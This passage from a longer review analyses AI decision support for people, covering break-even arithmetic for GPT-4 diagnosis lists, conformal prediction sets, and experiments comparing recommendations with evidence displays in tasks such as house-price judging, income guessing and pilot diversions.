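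The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for a list to beat a single answer. With a single answer that is right 95% of the time and a list with a 99% hit rate, the doctors would have to pick correctly from 88% of the lists that contain the answer. If the AI were always right, a list would win only if people picked the right answer from several options more often than they accepted it on its own, which seems unlikely.

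Both formulas weight every mistake equally. A clinic might reasonably prefer a list that yields slightly lower accuracy than a single answer if it prevents deadly mistakes, such as a missed ectopic pregnancy.

### What a reader of GPT-4's lists would have to do

*Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed lists of ten diagnoses that three chatbots had produced in the summer of 2023 for 392 published case reports. GPT-4's lists contained the correct diagnosis in 86.7% of cases, and its first item was correct in 54.6%. To match a reader who saw only the first item and always accepted it, a reader who saw the whole list and chose only from it would have to pick correctly from 63% of the lists that contained the answer (54.6 ÷ 86.7), compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

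The same division works for other lists. The last three rows of the table come from *ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists for Complex Case–Derived Clinical Vignettes*, which used 52 different cases and also included lists written by physicians.

| Who wrote the list | First item right | Right item in the ten | Reader must pick correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (392 cases) | 54.6% | 86.7% | 63% |
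| Bard (392 cases) | 31.4% | 68.6% | 46% |
| Llama 2 (392 cases) | 23.0% | 54.6% | 42% |
| GPT-4 (52 cases) | 60% | 83% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 (52 cases) | 42% | 73% | 58% |
| Physicians (52 cases) | 50% | 75% | 67% |

The last column also shows how often the list's author put the right diagnosis first when the list included it. To match the author's single answer, a reader given the ten items unordered has to choose among them as well as the author did. A doctor who can examine the patient may well manage that, but a patient with only the list probably can't.

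Hirosawa and colleagues incidentally tested a very weak way of choosing from a list. They gave each case to a small language model and measured how predictable the name of each listed diagnosis then was to the model. The correct diagnosis was the most predictable in only 24% of the GPT-4 lists that contained it. Choosing the most predictable diagnosis would therefore give the right answer in 82 of the 392 cases, compared with 214 for taking GPT-4's first item.

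These models are old, and published case reports tend to feature unusual diseases and were written by people who already knew the diagnosis. Newer models named the final diagnosis more than 90% of the time on the textbook cases that Rao and colleagues used, so even a list that always included the correct diagnosis could add less than ten percentage points.

### Building a list with a chosen hit rate

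GPT-4's lists had ten items because it was asked for ten. With *conformal prediction*, which the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, the user instead chooses the hit rate, and the method sets the length of each list to meet it. The method builds on a model that already works well, as *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains, and makes no new predictions itself.

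*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version. Suppose a model uses a photograph of a skin lesion to assign a probability to each of seven conditions, and a clinic wants lists that leave out the right condition at most 10% of the time.

1. The clinic collects 99 cases with known diagnoses that the model never saw in training. These are the calibration cases.
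2. Each case gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If the model gave it 90%, the score is 0.1. If the model gave it 5%, the score is 0.95. High scores mean that the model was badly wrong.
3. The clinic sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. With other numbers, it would round the position up.
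4. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.80. For each new patient, the list then includes every condition with a score of 0.80 or less, which means every condition to which the model gives at least 20%.

The list has one item if the model gives one condition a 93% probability, and three items if it gives three conditions 40%, 30% and 22%.

The method works because a new patient's score, though unknown, is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. It falls in one of the first 90 places 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the correct diagnosis is on the list. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to hold. Even if the model produced random numbers, the lists would include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, but they would be too long to be useful.

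The guarantee is an average over all patients. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Lists that are always right for A and always wrong for B have a 90% hit rate. If the clinic knows the groups in advance, it can calibrate the lists separately for each one, but no method can guarantee the hit rate for every individual patient.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With only 99 cases, the true hit rate will usually be between 84% and 95%. With 1,000, it is typically between 88% and 92%.

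New cases must also resemble the calibration cases. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee depends on this resemblance, not on whether the model is correct. A clinic that calibrated on patients referred by specialists could not rely on the 90% guarantee for walk-in patients.

Finally, a higher hit rate means longer lists, as the method will "hedge its prediction by offering more options" (*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, 2025). Longer lists raise *h* but tend to lower *s*, and conformal prediction controls only *h*. How far *s* might fall depends on the reader. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) considers two imaginary readers, an expert who always recognises the right item and a guesser who picks at random. With a hit rate of 92% and three items on every list, the expert would be right 92%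 of the time and the guesser about 31%.

Real readers are somewhere in between. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of such a list is "underdefined". A doctor given a list of two conditions with a 95% guarantee can't tell from it whether they are equally likely or one is nine times as likely as the other.

Sometimes, though, the doctor doesn't have to choose, and *s* doesn't matter. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) shows that the guarantee also covers any decision that is acceptable for everything on the list. If a cream is safe for all three listed conditions, it is safe for the patient's actual condition at least as often as the list contains that condition.

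### Trials of lists as advice

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 people recruited online. Each person did one of three tasks: name an object in a photograph taken from an odd angle and shown for about a fifth of a second, name the emotion in a Reddit comment, or say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to. Each person got either no help, a list of the model's top three answers, or a conformal list calibrated to include the right answer about as often as the top-three list. Neither list showed how the model ranked the items, and people could choose an answer that wasn't listed.

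People given conformal lists were more accurate than people given top-three lists on all three tasks, and more accurate than people without help. In the emotion task, the conformal group got 59.1% right and the top-three group got 55.4%. So varying the length of the list with the model's confidence improves accuracy.

The main trial doesn't show that lists beat single answers, because no group in it received a single answer. Cresswell and colleagues did report how often the model's first choice was right, which is the score a person would get by always accepting it.

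| Task | Model's first answer right | Hit rate of conformal list | Average length | People must pick correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 89% |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 73% |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 93% |

The last column applies the break-even formula, assuming that people never find an answer missing from the list. In the emotion task, people scored 59.1% overall, so they can't have picked correctly from more than about 64% of the lists that contained the answer, and they needed 73% to match the model alone. The model alone also beat people with lists on the names task. On the object task, people beat the model with or without help.

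The lists helped most when they had only one item, which is in effect a recommendation. Lists averaged fewer than two items on two of the tasks, so many must have had only one. Part of the benefit therefore came from the model giving a single answer when its confidence was high and offering alternatives when it was low. When Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient method that lengthened the emotion lists from an average of 2.49 items to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because there were fewer one-item lists.

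Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared lists with single answers. They divided 600 people into four groups, who saw no predictions, the model's first answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal list designed to include the correct answer 95% of the time. The first answer and the top ten came with the model's probabilities. Each person labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 categories. Four were ordinary photographs, and the other 12 had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which the model had not been calibrated for.

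A list could help much more on some images than on others. On the 20 easy ordinary images in the pool, the model's first answer was always right, so a list could only hinder. On the 20 corrupted images that were hardest for the model, its first answer was right once, its top ten contained the right answer eight times, and the conformal lists contained it 18 times. But those conformal lists were very long, averaging 30 names for half of the images and 91 for the other half.

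The results mostly fit the formulas. For easy images, people with conformal lists did no better than people with the model's first answer or its top ten, and sometimes did worse. For corrupted images, the conformal lists had some advantage, especially when short. Zhang and colleagues balanced easy and hard images, so the trial can't show which display would work best in everyday use, where the result depends on how often images are too hard for the model.

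The choice of images mattered even more in an earlier experiment by Babbar and colleagues, which compared conformal lists with single answers. People trusted the lists more, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the experiment, with only 15 people in each group, was too small to detect a difference in accuracy. Cresswell and colleagues add that the experimenters hand-picked the images, including some where the model's first answer was wrong, which favours the list.

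### Lists that people may not leave

In most of these experiments people could ignore the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared a strict list, from which people had to choose, with a lenient list, where they could also click "Other" and choose any category. The 2,751 participants sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and truck, and gave 194,407 answers in total.

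People on their own were right 76.0% of the time, and the model's first answer was right 84.8% of the time. People with strict lists were more accurate than people with lenient ones at every setting that performed well.

In the formula, *e* is zero for a strict list because people can't give an answer that isn't listed. A lenient list lets people sometimes give the right answer when the list omits it, but it also lets them choose an unlisted answer when the list contains the right one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people correctly answered outside the list less often than they made errors on lists that contained the right answer. That comparison is somewhat unfair to lenient lists because some of those errors came from people picking a wrong item from the list, which a strict list doesn't prevent, so the difference in overall accuracy is better evidence.

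They also developed a method for choosing how long the lists should be. A 95% hit rate isn't necessarily best, since a shorter list with a lower hit rate may be easier to use. Testing every setting on people would be slow, so they assumed that someone who picks the right category from a list would also have picked it from a shorter list that still contained it, and that someone who misses it on a list would also have missed it on a longer one. Each answer then gives information about many settings at once, so the method can quickly find the one at which people are most accurate.

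A strict list can cause harm by excluding the right answer when the person would have chosen it alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) examine this harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* and find a trade-off between it and average accuracy. The harm would probably matter more for a doctor who has spoken to the patient than for someone looking at a noisy photograph of a truck, because the doctor may know something that the model doesn't.

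The same approach can work for a series of decisions. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player puts out the fire in one burning square. An AI scored every possible move, and the system blocked those that scored too far below the best one. The cutoff ranged from allowing only the AI's preferred move to allowing every move.

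People did best with fairly tight limits. At the best setting, they scored on average 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The 2.31% gain is more impressive than it looks, because the AI alone was already much better at the game than unaided people. But the researchers chose the best setting using the same games in which they measured its advantage, so some of that gain may be luck. They also acknowledge that they tested only one toy task.

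These are the best results for lists, but they don't fit framing mode well. A strict list blocks every option that isn't on it, so it leaves the person less freedom than an ordinary recommendation, which anyone can reject. The system also has to score the options to decide which ones to block. The experiments suggest that people can improve on a good model's choices when the model restricts them to a few plausible options, but not that people do better when a model sets out the options and lets them choose freely.

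Newer work has focused on designing better lists. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) reviews this work and mentions a method that builds each list step by step and improved people's accuracy over standard conformal lists. It also notes that in all these studies the person receives one list and then decides, unlike in a conversation with an assistant. The participants were mostly members of the public doing simple tasks, although one trial gave doctors treating sepsis short lists of treatment options.

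### Decisions without a fixed set of answers

Conformal prediction needs a complete list of possible answers, a score for each one, and past cases with known right answers. The skin lesion model covers seven conditions, and the photographs had 16 categories. Someone who asks an assistant how to deal with a failing business has no such list. The assistant generates its options as it writes, and if it never generates the option of selling the company, that option has no score, so lowering the threshold won't add it to the options shown.

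Even in diagnosis, free-text lists are hard to calibrate, because someone has to judge whether each list contains the right diagnosis. In one case used by Hirosawa and colleagues, the official diagnosis was "soft tissue metastasis from pancreatic adenocarcinoma" and GPT-4 had written "metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma", which physicians counted as correct. Two physicians judged all the lists and agreed 88.9% of the time, and a third settled the disagreements. A clinic that wanted a guaranteed hit rate would need such judgements for every calibration case. It could more easily measure the hit rate of an assistant's lists on past cases, as Hirosawa and colleagues did, but then it would have to accept whatever rate it found.

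The 62-year-old man choosing a treatment for prostate cancer has a short list of options, but his choice has no right answer to check against, so neither *a* nor *h* has a value for it. A conformal list could still help with a factual part of the choice, such as the true grade of his tumour. But pathologists can examine the whole gland only in men who had it removed, and a list calibrated on those men might not be reliable for a man still deciding whether to have surgery.

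## Experiments that replaced the recommendation with evidence

A bare list doesn't help people choose among the options. Miller's proposed evaluative AI would also supply evidence for and against each one, and three experiments have compared this kind of support with recommendations. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and the tasks had known answers, such as the sale price of a house.

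### How evidence can contain a verdict

Le and colleagues built their evidence displays on *weight of evidence*, a measure that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. It compares how likely a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

> Weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h)]

Here *h* is the hypothesis, *x* is the evidence, and P(x | h) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

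Suppose the hypothesis is that a house sold for a high price, and that 60% of high-priced houses are less than 20 years old, compared with 15% of other houses. If this house is less than 20 years old, its age has a weight of log(0.60 ÷ 0.15), or 1.39 using natural logarithms. The weight is positive, so the age supports the hypothesis. If the house has no fireplace, and 20% of high-priced houses lack one compared with 60% of the others, that evidence has a weight of log(0.20 ÷ 0.60), or −1.10, which counts against a high price. Evidence that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero.

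The weights are useful because they can be added together. If a third of all houses are high-priced, the odds before anyone looks at this house are 1 to 2, and the logarithm of those odds is −0.69. Adding the weights 1.39 and −1.10 to that gives about −0.41, which means odds of 2 to 3. The chance of a high price has risen from 33% to 40%.

When every hypothesis starts out equally likely, as in Le and colleagues' data, the model predicts the one with the highest total, so the totals reveal its prediction even if it isn't stated.

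There are good reasons not to trust the sum. It treats each piece of evidence as independent, but well-built houses probably tend to have good kitchens, so adding both weights counts some of the same information twice. Le and colleagues also suggest that people should discount evidence they consider unimportant. A photograph of a skin lesion may show dense hair, and if the model gives the hair a large weight, a doctor should ignore it. Lines of hair are indeed one of the seven features in the materials for a skin cancer study described in *Domain 2*, in which participants make diagnoses both with recommendations and with evidence alone.

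Some of the people developing evaluative AI now want the system to add up the evidence openly. Yin and colleagues define its task as ranking the hypotheses. In their example, symptoms support or count against several diagnoses, which in turn support or count against several treatments. With equal starting weights, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, and a drug that opens the airways gets 0.31. They don't regard this ranking as a final decision, and they want to let users change a weight, add evidence or dispute the order. That would make the ranking easier to challenge than an ordinary recommendation, but it is still a verdict. They acknowledge that small changes in the evidence might reorder it, and they do not test their proposed design on users.

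### Judging house prices

Le and colleagues recruited 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, its location and the quality of its construction, and divided 100 points among the three price ranges according to how likely they thought each one was. They also got one of three kinds of help:

- *Recommendation:* the model's predicted price range, with the weights of evidence for it.
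- *Evidence for an unnamed answer:* the same weights, without the price range they referred to.
- *Evidence for every answer:* the weights for all three price ranges, with no prediction.

| Result | Recommendation | Evidence for an unnamed answer | Evidence for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
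| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence for every answer had significantly better Brier scores than both other groups, and took no longer. They agreed with the model when it was wrong much less often than the recommendation group did, but disagreed with it somewhat more often when it was right. This is the best experimental support for the premise that people decide at least as well without a recommendation.

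However, the improvement in the Brier score was small, and every group's average was worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time. One reason is that Le and colleagues chose houses so that the model was wrong about six of the 12, including three about which it was highly confident.

That choice also favoured the evidence display. As Le and colleagues calculate the two rates, over-reliance is the share of wrong answers on houses the model got wrong, and under-reliance is the share of wrong answers on houses it got right. Their results therefore imply these accuracies:

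| Houses | Recommendation | Evidence for every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 82% | 76% |
| Model wrong | 26% | 47% |
| All 12 | 54% | 61% |

Showing evidence instead of a recommendation lowered people's accuracy by about 7 percentage points when the model was right and raised it by about 21 when the model was wrong. If people's accuracy in each case stayed the same with a better model, the two displays would lead to equal overall accuracy when the model was right about 76% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, people would get 77% of answers right with recommendations and 73% with evidence. This projection is rough, because people might treat a better model differently, but it suggests that Le and colleagues' result depends heavily on how often the model was wrong.

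In a smaller experiment on how people used the evidence, 95 new participants judged the same houses and explained their answers in writing. People who saw evidence for every possible answer mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups on 10 of the 12 houses. They could also see when the model's evidence did not clearly favour one answer. For one house, a participant noticed that the evidence for a low price was about as strong as the evidence for a medium one, and chose between them by looking at the weight for the house's age.

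For another house, all six weights supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the right answer was high. They were misled without seeing a recommendation because the evidence came from the same model that would have made one. The display let them compare hypotheses but gave them no independent way to check the weights. This bears on the premise that people correct faulty frames more easily than faulty recommendations. People may catch a weak case by comparing it with a stronger one, but the comparison makes things worse when an error makes the wrong case look strong.

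Miller also argues that recommendations take control away from people. In the main experiment, though, people who got recommendations and people who saw evidence for every answer gave similar ratings for their sense of control, the difficulty of the task and their trust in the tool. Le and colleagues suggest this was because each person saw only one kind of help and had nothing to compare it with. The skin cancer study avoids this problem by having each participant use both kinds and say which is better.

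### Guessing incomes

A second test of Miller's idea found no benefit. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four real people earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each person, including age, education, health, and whether they smoked. They earned £3 plus a bonus of up to £6 for good estimates.

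The experiment had five groups. One had no AI help, and another saw only the AI's estimate, such as "73%". A third saw evidence for and against a high income, both as bar charts and in words. A fourth saw the estimate and the evidence together. The last group, which Kornowicz calls Evaluative AI, had to click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

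| Help | Brier score | Average time per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| AI's estimate only | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence shown | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| None | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Estimate and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The differences in Brier scores were not statistically significant overall, but that doesn't show that the groups did equally well. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.057, about three times its standard error. That would be hard to attribute to chance if Kornowicz had planned to compare only those two groups, but it is the largest of ten possible comparisons, so some of it is probably luck. Individual scores were also noisy because each participant made only four estimates. The experiment doesn't support the claim that evidence on request is as good as a recommendation, and it gives some reason to suspect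 that it is worse.

Of the 91 people who could request evidence, 57 (63%) opened both sides every time. They usually clicked the second button within a few seconds of the first, though opening the evidence doesn't mean they thought about it.

Kornowicz also asked participants afterwards how they had made their decisions. People without AI help mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the people they had judged, compared with 2.0 for those who saw only the AI's estimate and 1.6 for those who could request evidence. Kornowicz takes this as a sign that participants handed some of their thinking over to the AI, but they may instead have used part of their answer to describe the AI. Either way, there is no sign that evidence made people examine the facts more closely than an estimate did, which was one of the main hopes for evaluative AI.

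### Why the two experiments may disagree

The most important difference may be how often the model was right. Kornowicz's model would have been right for 15 of the 20 people in the pool (75%), compared with 50% in the house price experiment. With a model that is right 75% of the time, the reliance rates that Le and colleagues measured would lead to almost identical accuracy with recommendations and with evidence. The two results may therefore be compatible, although the tasks differ too much to be sure.

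The recommendations also took different forms. Le and colleagues' model named a price range without giving its confidence, so people in the recommendation group could not easily tell a near tie from a clear win, while the group with evidence for every answer could. Kornowicz's AI gave its estimate as a probability, which showed how confident it was and which participants could copy as their answer. Someone who did so for all 20 people in the pool would have scored 0.178, close to the 0.173 that people with the estimate actually scored. People with only the evidence had to turn bars and phrases such as "a strong negative argument" into a percentage. Doing this badly worsens their Brier score, even if they correctly judge which side is stronger.

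The income experiment also gave people more evidence to weigh, with up to 20 characteristics instead of six. In a pretest, Kornowicz found that people had trouble understanding bar charts like the ones Le and colleagues used, and so added explanations in words. Le and colleagues showed weights of evidence by default, while Kornowicz's last group had to ask for them. The group that saw the evidence without asking scored 0.185, and it would be a fairer comparison with the house price experiment than the group that did worst.

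Miller intended evaluative AI for people with relevant expertise making fairly important decisions. Neither experiment tested such people, and guessing a stranger's income isn't a very important decision, even with a £6 bonus. Doctors might make much better use of evidence, or they might have less time to look at it.

### How much evidence people want before saying yes

Two groups can be equally accurate and make different kinds of mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the example of two equally accurate forensic analysts who use AI to look for suspects in thousands of files. One may accuse more innocent people while the other misses more guilty ones.

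Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It uses two rates. The hit rate, H, is how often someone says yes when the answer is yes, which is different from the hit rate of a list. The false alarm rate, F, is how often they say yes when the answer is no. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well they tell the two apart, and the *evidence threshold*, written c, measures how much evidence they need before saying yes:

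> d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
>
> c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% becomes about −1 and 2.3% becomes about −2.

Suppose one analyst identifies 84% of guilty suspects and accuses 16% of innocent ones. Her sensitivity is 1 − (−1) = 2, and her threshold is 0, meaning she leans neither way. A colleague identifies 50% of guilty suspects and accuses 2.3% of innocent ones. His sensitivity is also 2, since 0 − (−2) = 2, but his threshold is 1. He distinguishes guilty people from innocent ones as well as she does, but needs more evidence before he accuses anyone.

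Benk and Miller tested 290 people in Britain on word puzzles. Participants saw 16 words and had to decide whether they included a group that fit a given theme. If the theme was dances, for instance, "tap" and "swing" could be there for other reasons. GPT-4 supplied the AI help and was right 70% of the time. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback as training and then ten without.

Accuracy, measured by Brier scores, did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did sensitivity. The thresholds did. Subtracting the estimated shifts from the baseline gives these values:

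| Help | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.16 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | 1.07 |
| Recommendation | 0.97 |
| Recommendation, with alternatives to explore | 0.95 |
| Recommendation, with explanation | 0.82 |

All three groups that got recommendations had significantly lower thresholds than people without help, but the group that got only evidence did not. Thresholds also fell between training and testing in two of the recommendation groups. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a hidden bias, while evidence alone leaves people's own standards unchanged.

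Whether the lower thresholds were a bias depends on the right threshold, and the baseline was extremely cautious. If people had a sensitivity of 1, a threshold of 1.16 would lead them to find only 25% of the themes present and report 5% of those absent. Lowering the threshold to 0.82 would raise these figures to 37% and 9%. That would be an improvement if present and absent themes were equally common and both kinds of mistake equally bad, in which case the ideal threshold would be 0. The cautious threshold would be much easier to defend if reporting an absent theme were far worse than missing a present one. The experiment shows that recommendations change how people balance the two kinds of mistake, but not that the change is for the worse.

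The contrast between evidence and recommendations is also less clear than the significance tests suggest. The thresholds of people given evidence alone and people given a plain recommendation differ by 0.10, which could easily be chance because each estimated shift has a standard error of 0.06. The evidence-only group differs more from people given a recommendation with an explanation, which fits Miller's view that explanations make an answer more persuasive without helping people check it.

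A single threshold for each group also mixes cases where the AI's answer was yes with cases where it was no. Someone who sensibly trusts an AI that is right 70% of the time should need less evidence of their own to say yes in the first case, and more in the second. Separate thresholds would show whether people were doing this or had just become more willing to say yes regardless of the AI's answer.

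Better knowledge of the task improved people's sensitivity but didn't affect their thresholds. Benk and Miller take this to mean that experts are no less susceptible. But the experts in this study were members of the public who were good at word puzzles. A forensic analyst who has learned how much evidence a court requires might hold to that standard more firmly.

The time difference was much larger than in the other experiments. People with evidence alone spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those with a plain recommendation. For an analyst with 1,000 files to check, the difference would add more than five hours, with no gain in accuracy. People may have learned something from the extra time, because sensitivity rose between training and testing in every group, and most in the group with evidence alone.

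### Learning from explanations without answers

A tool that withholds the answer could be worth using even when it doesn't improve immediate decisions, if people learn more by working out the answer themselves. Gajos and Mamykina tested whether they do in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022). According to Kornowicz, people who got an explanation without a recommendation made better decisions and learned more.

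The house price experiment seems to contradict this. People who saw evidence for an unnamed answer had the worst Brier scores, and chose the wrong answer for 41% of the houses the model got right. Le and colleagues suggest that Gajos and Mamykina's explanations led more directly to the solution. With house prices, people had to work out which price range the weights referred to, and many gave up and relied on the facts about the house.

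If this is right, explanations work without an answer when readers can easily infer it. Such an explanation is close to a recommendation that takes a little effort to read, and the effort may be what helps people learn. Le and colleagues also point out that the AI in the earlier study was always correct. Anyone who inferred its answer was therefore right, so the study can't show whether people would have noticed a mistake.

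Other experiments that Kornowicz reviews had mixed results. Lai and Tan (2019) highlighted the words in a text that had influenced a model's classification, which helped people slightly. Adding the model's answer helped them more. Carton and colleagues (2020) used an AI that was worse than the participants at the task, and found no benefit from explanations, recommendations or both. So withholding the answer has sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and the form of an AI's help may hardly matter when the AI has little to contribute.

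### Evidence that people can check

The weights and charts in these experiments all described what a model had inferred. By reading source documents, a person can find out that the model was wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that showed participants a claim, an AI's prediction about it and, in some cases, an explanation. Participants could also open the documents that the prediction was based on.

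About two-thirds of participants opened every document, and nearly all opened at least one for each claim. In Kornowicz's experiment, a similar share (63%) opened all the evidence, even though reading documents takes more effort than looking at a chart. The documents opened beside the claim instead of on another website, which probably helped. Participants with access to the documents judged the AI's output successfully whichever kind of explanation they got.

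*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, also reports that people relied less on the AI's advice and were more confident in their decisions when they used the documents. Because people chose when to open a document, this comparison can't show that reading it caused these differences. They may have opened more documents when they already doubted the AI.

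These participants saw the AI's verdict the whole time. If they could still judge it well, the benefit came from having something to check it against, which a designer can provide without removing the verdict. The house price experiment removed the verdict but gave people nothing to check the evidence against, and when the weights were misleading, everyone got the answer wrong. None of these experiments combined the two approaches by giving people source documents for and against each option and no verdict.

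### Withholding advice some of the time

An assistant could also give recommendations for some decisions and not for others. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's willingness to take the advice they do get. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. The AI advised one group on every decision. It told the other group that it would be selective, then withheld advice on some decisions.

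People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the AI's advice when it advised on only some decisions, while people who didn't consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less. Confident people probably tire of comparing the AI's view with their own, and selective advice gives them a rest. When they received constant advice, they accepted less of it as the experiment went on, even though all of it was sound. Less confident people still had to decide when the AI gave no advice, but without the help they were counting on.

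The AI withheld its advice at random, so these effects don't depend on withholding it at well-chosen moments. But it offered nothing in place of the advice. An assistant in framing mode would at least set out the options and the evidence, which might make up for some of what less confident people lost. The experiments on house prices, incomes and word puzzles average the results for each kind of help over everyone in the group, which could hide the same split between people who want to be left to decide and people who need an answer.

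## What happens when the machine is wrong: tests with pilots and doctors

Unlike the people who guessed house prices and strangers' incomes, pilots and doctors are trained for the decisions they make. Researchers have tested both professions with machines that were sometimes wrong, and these experiments bear most directly on the premise that people correct a faulty frame more easily than a faulty recommendation.

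### Aids that inform and aids that choose

In 2000, the engineering psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, these could be an alert about an abnormal symptom, a diagnosis, a recommended treatment and a pump that delivers the drug. Researchers often call automation of the first two stages "information automation" and automation of the third "decision automation".

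The four-stage scheme classes a diagnosis as information, but a diagnosis is also a conclusion, which framing mode would withhold. The scheme's categories therefore don't quite match the split between framing mode and recommendation mode, and most of the older experiments compare conclusions about the facts with conclusions about what to do.

In an early test, Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave people in a simulated air-defence task information about a target's status, a recommendation, or both. Wrong recommendations harmed performance more than wrong information did.

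Tests with pilots in simulated icing gave a similar result. Ice on an aircraft changes how it flies, and Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe a "smart icing system" that detects ice by measuring those changes in real time. A *status display* might show that there is ice on the tail and leave the response to the pilot, while a *command display* would show the pilot what to do. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had a status display, nine a command display and nine neither.

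Both status and command displays helped pilots when the system was right, but when it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with none. Performance suffered most with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice unless the system is perfectly reliable. That supports giving information without a recommendation, although false information alone still left pilots worse off than having no display.

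How often the machine is right also matters. Rovira and colleagues (2007) tested 18 people in a military simulation where they matched targets to weapons. When the aid was right 80% of the time, its mistakes reduced accuracy more if it chose the match than if it only gave information. When it was right 60% of the time, both kinds of aid caused problems.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation, most of them with students. It used a rank correlation, which would be +1 if performance always rose with more automation and −1 if it always fell. The average correlation was +0.51 while the machine worked and −0.34 after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Six of the experiments compared aids that analysed information with aids that chose an action. For those six, the average was +0.68 while the machine worked and −0.90 after it broke down.

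These numbers are weaker support for framing mode than they seem. In a breakdown the machine stops and a person takes over, which is different from following bad advice. A driver will notice that a navigation screen has gone blank but may not notice that it shows the wrong turning. The −0.90 also appears to come from only two of the six experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the criteria for choosing the 18 experiments were reasonable but doubt that researchers can use such results to predict how people will perform with any fairly complex system.

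### Pilots choosing where to land

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, ran a more realistic test with 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator. In each of three scenarios, something went wrong and the pilot had to choose an airport to divert to. Every pilot had a tablet with a map and a table of nearby airports, and each of four groups had a different version of it:

- *No AI:* only the map and the table.
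- *Recommendations:* up to three recommended airports once the emergency began, with problems at each airport marked in yellow or red.
- *Hints:* the coloured marks alone, which were also available before the emergency.
- *Both:* the coloured marks during normal flight, then recommendations in the emergency.

In the third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tablet's first recommendation was Hanover, which is close to Hamburg and had good weather. But many other planes bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and Hanover was running out of space. The software had no data on traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

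| Help | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendation group did significantly worse than the group without AI. The gap between the recommendation and hint groups is in the direction expected from the premise, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

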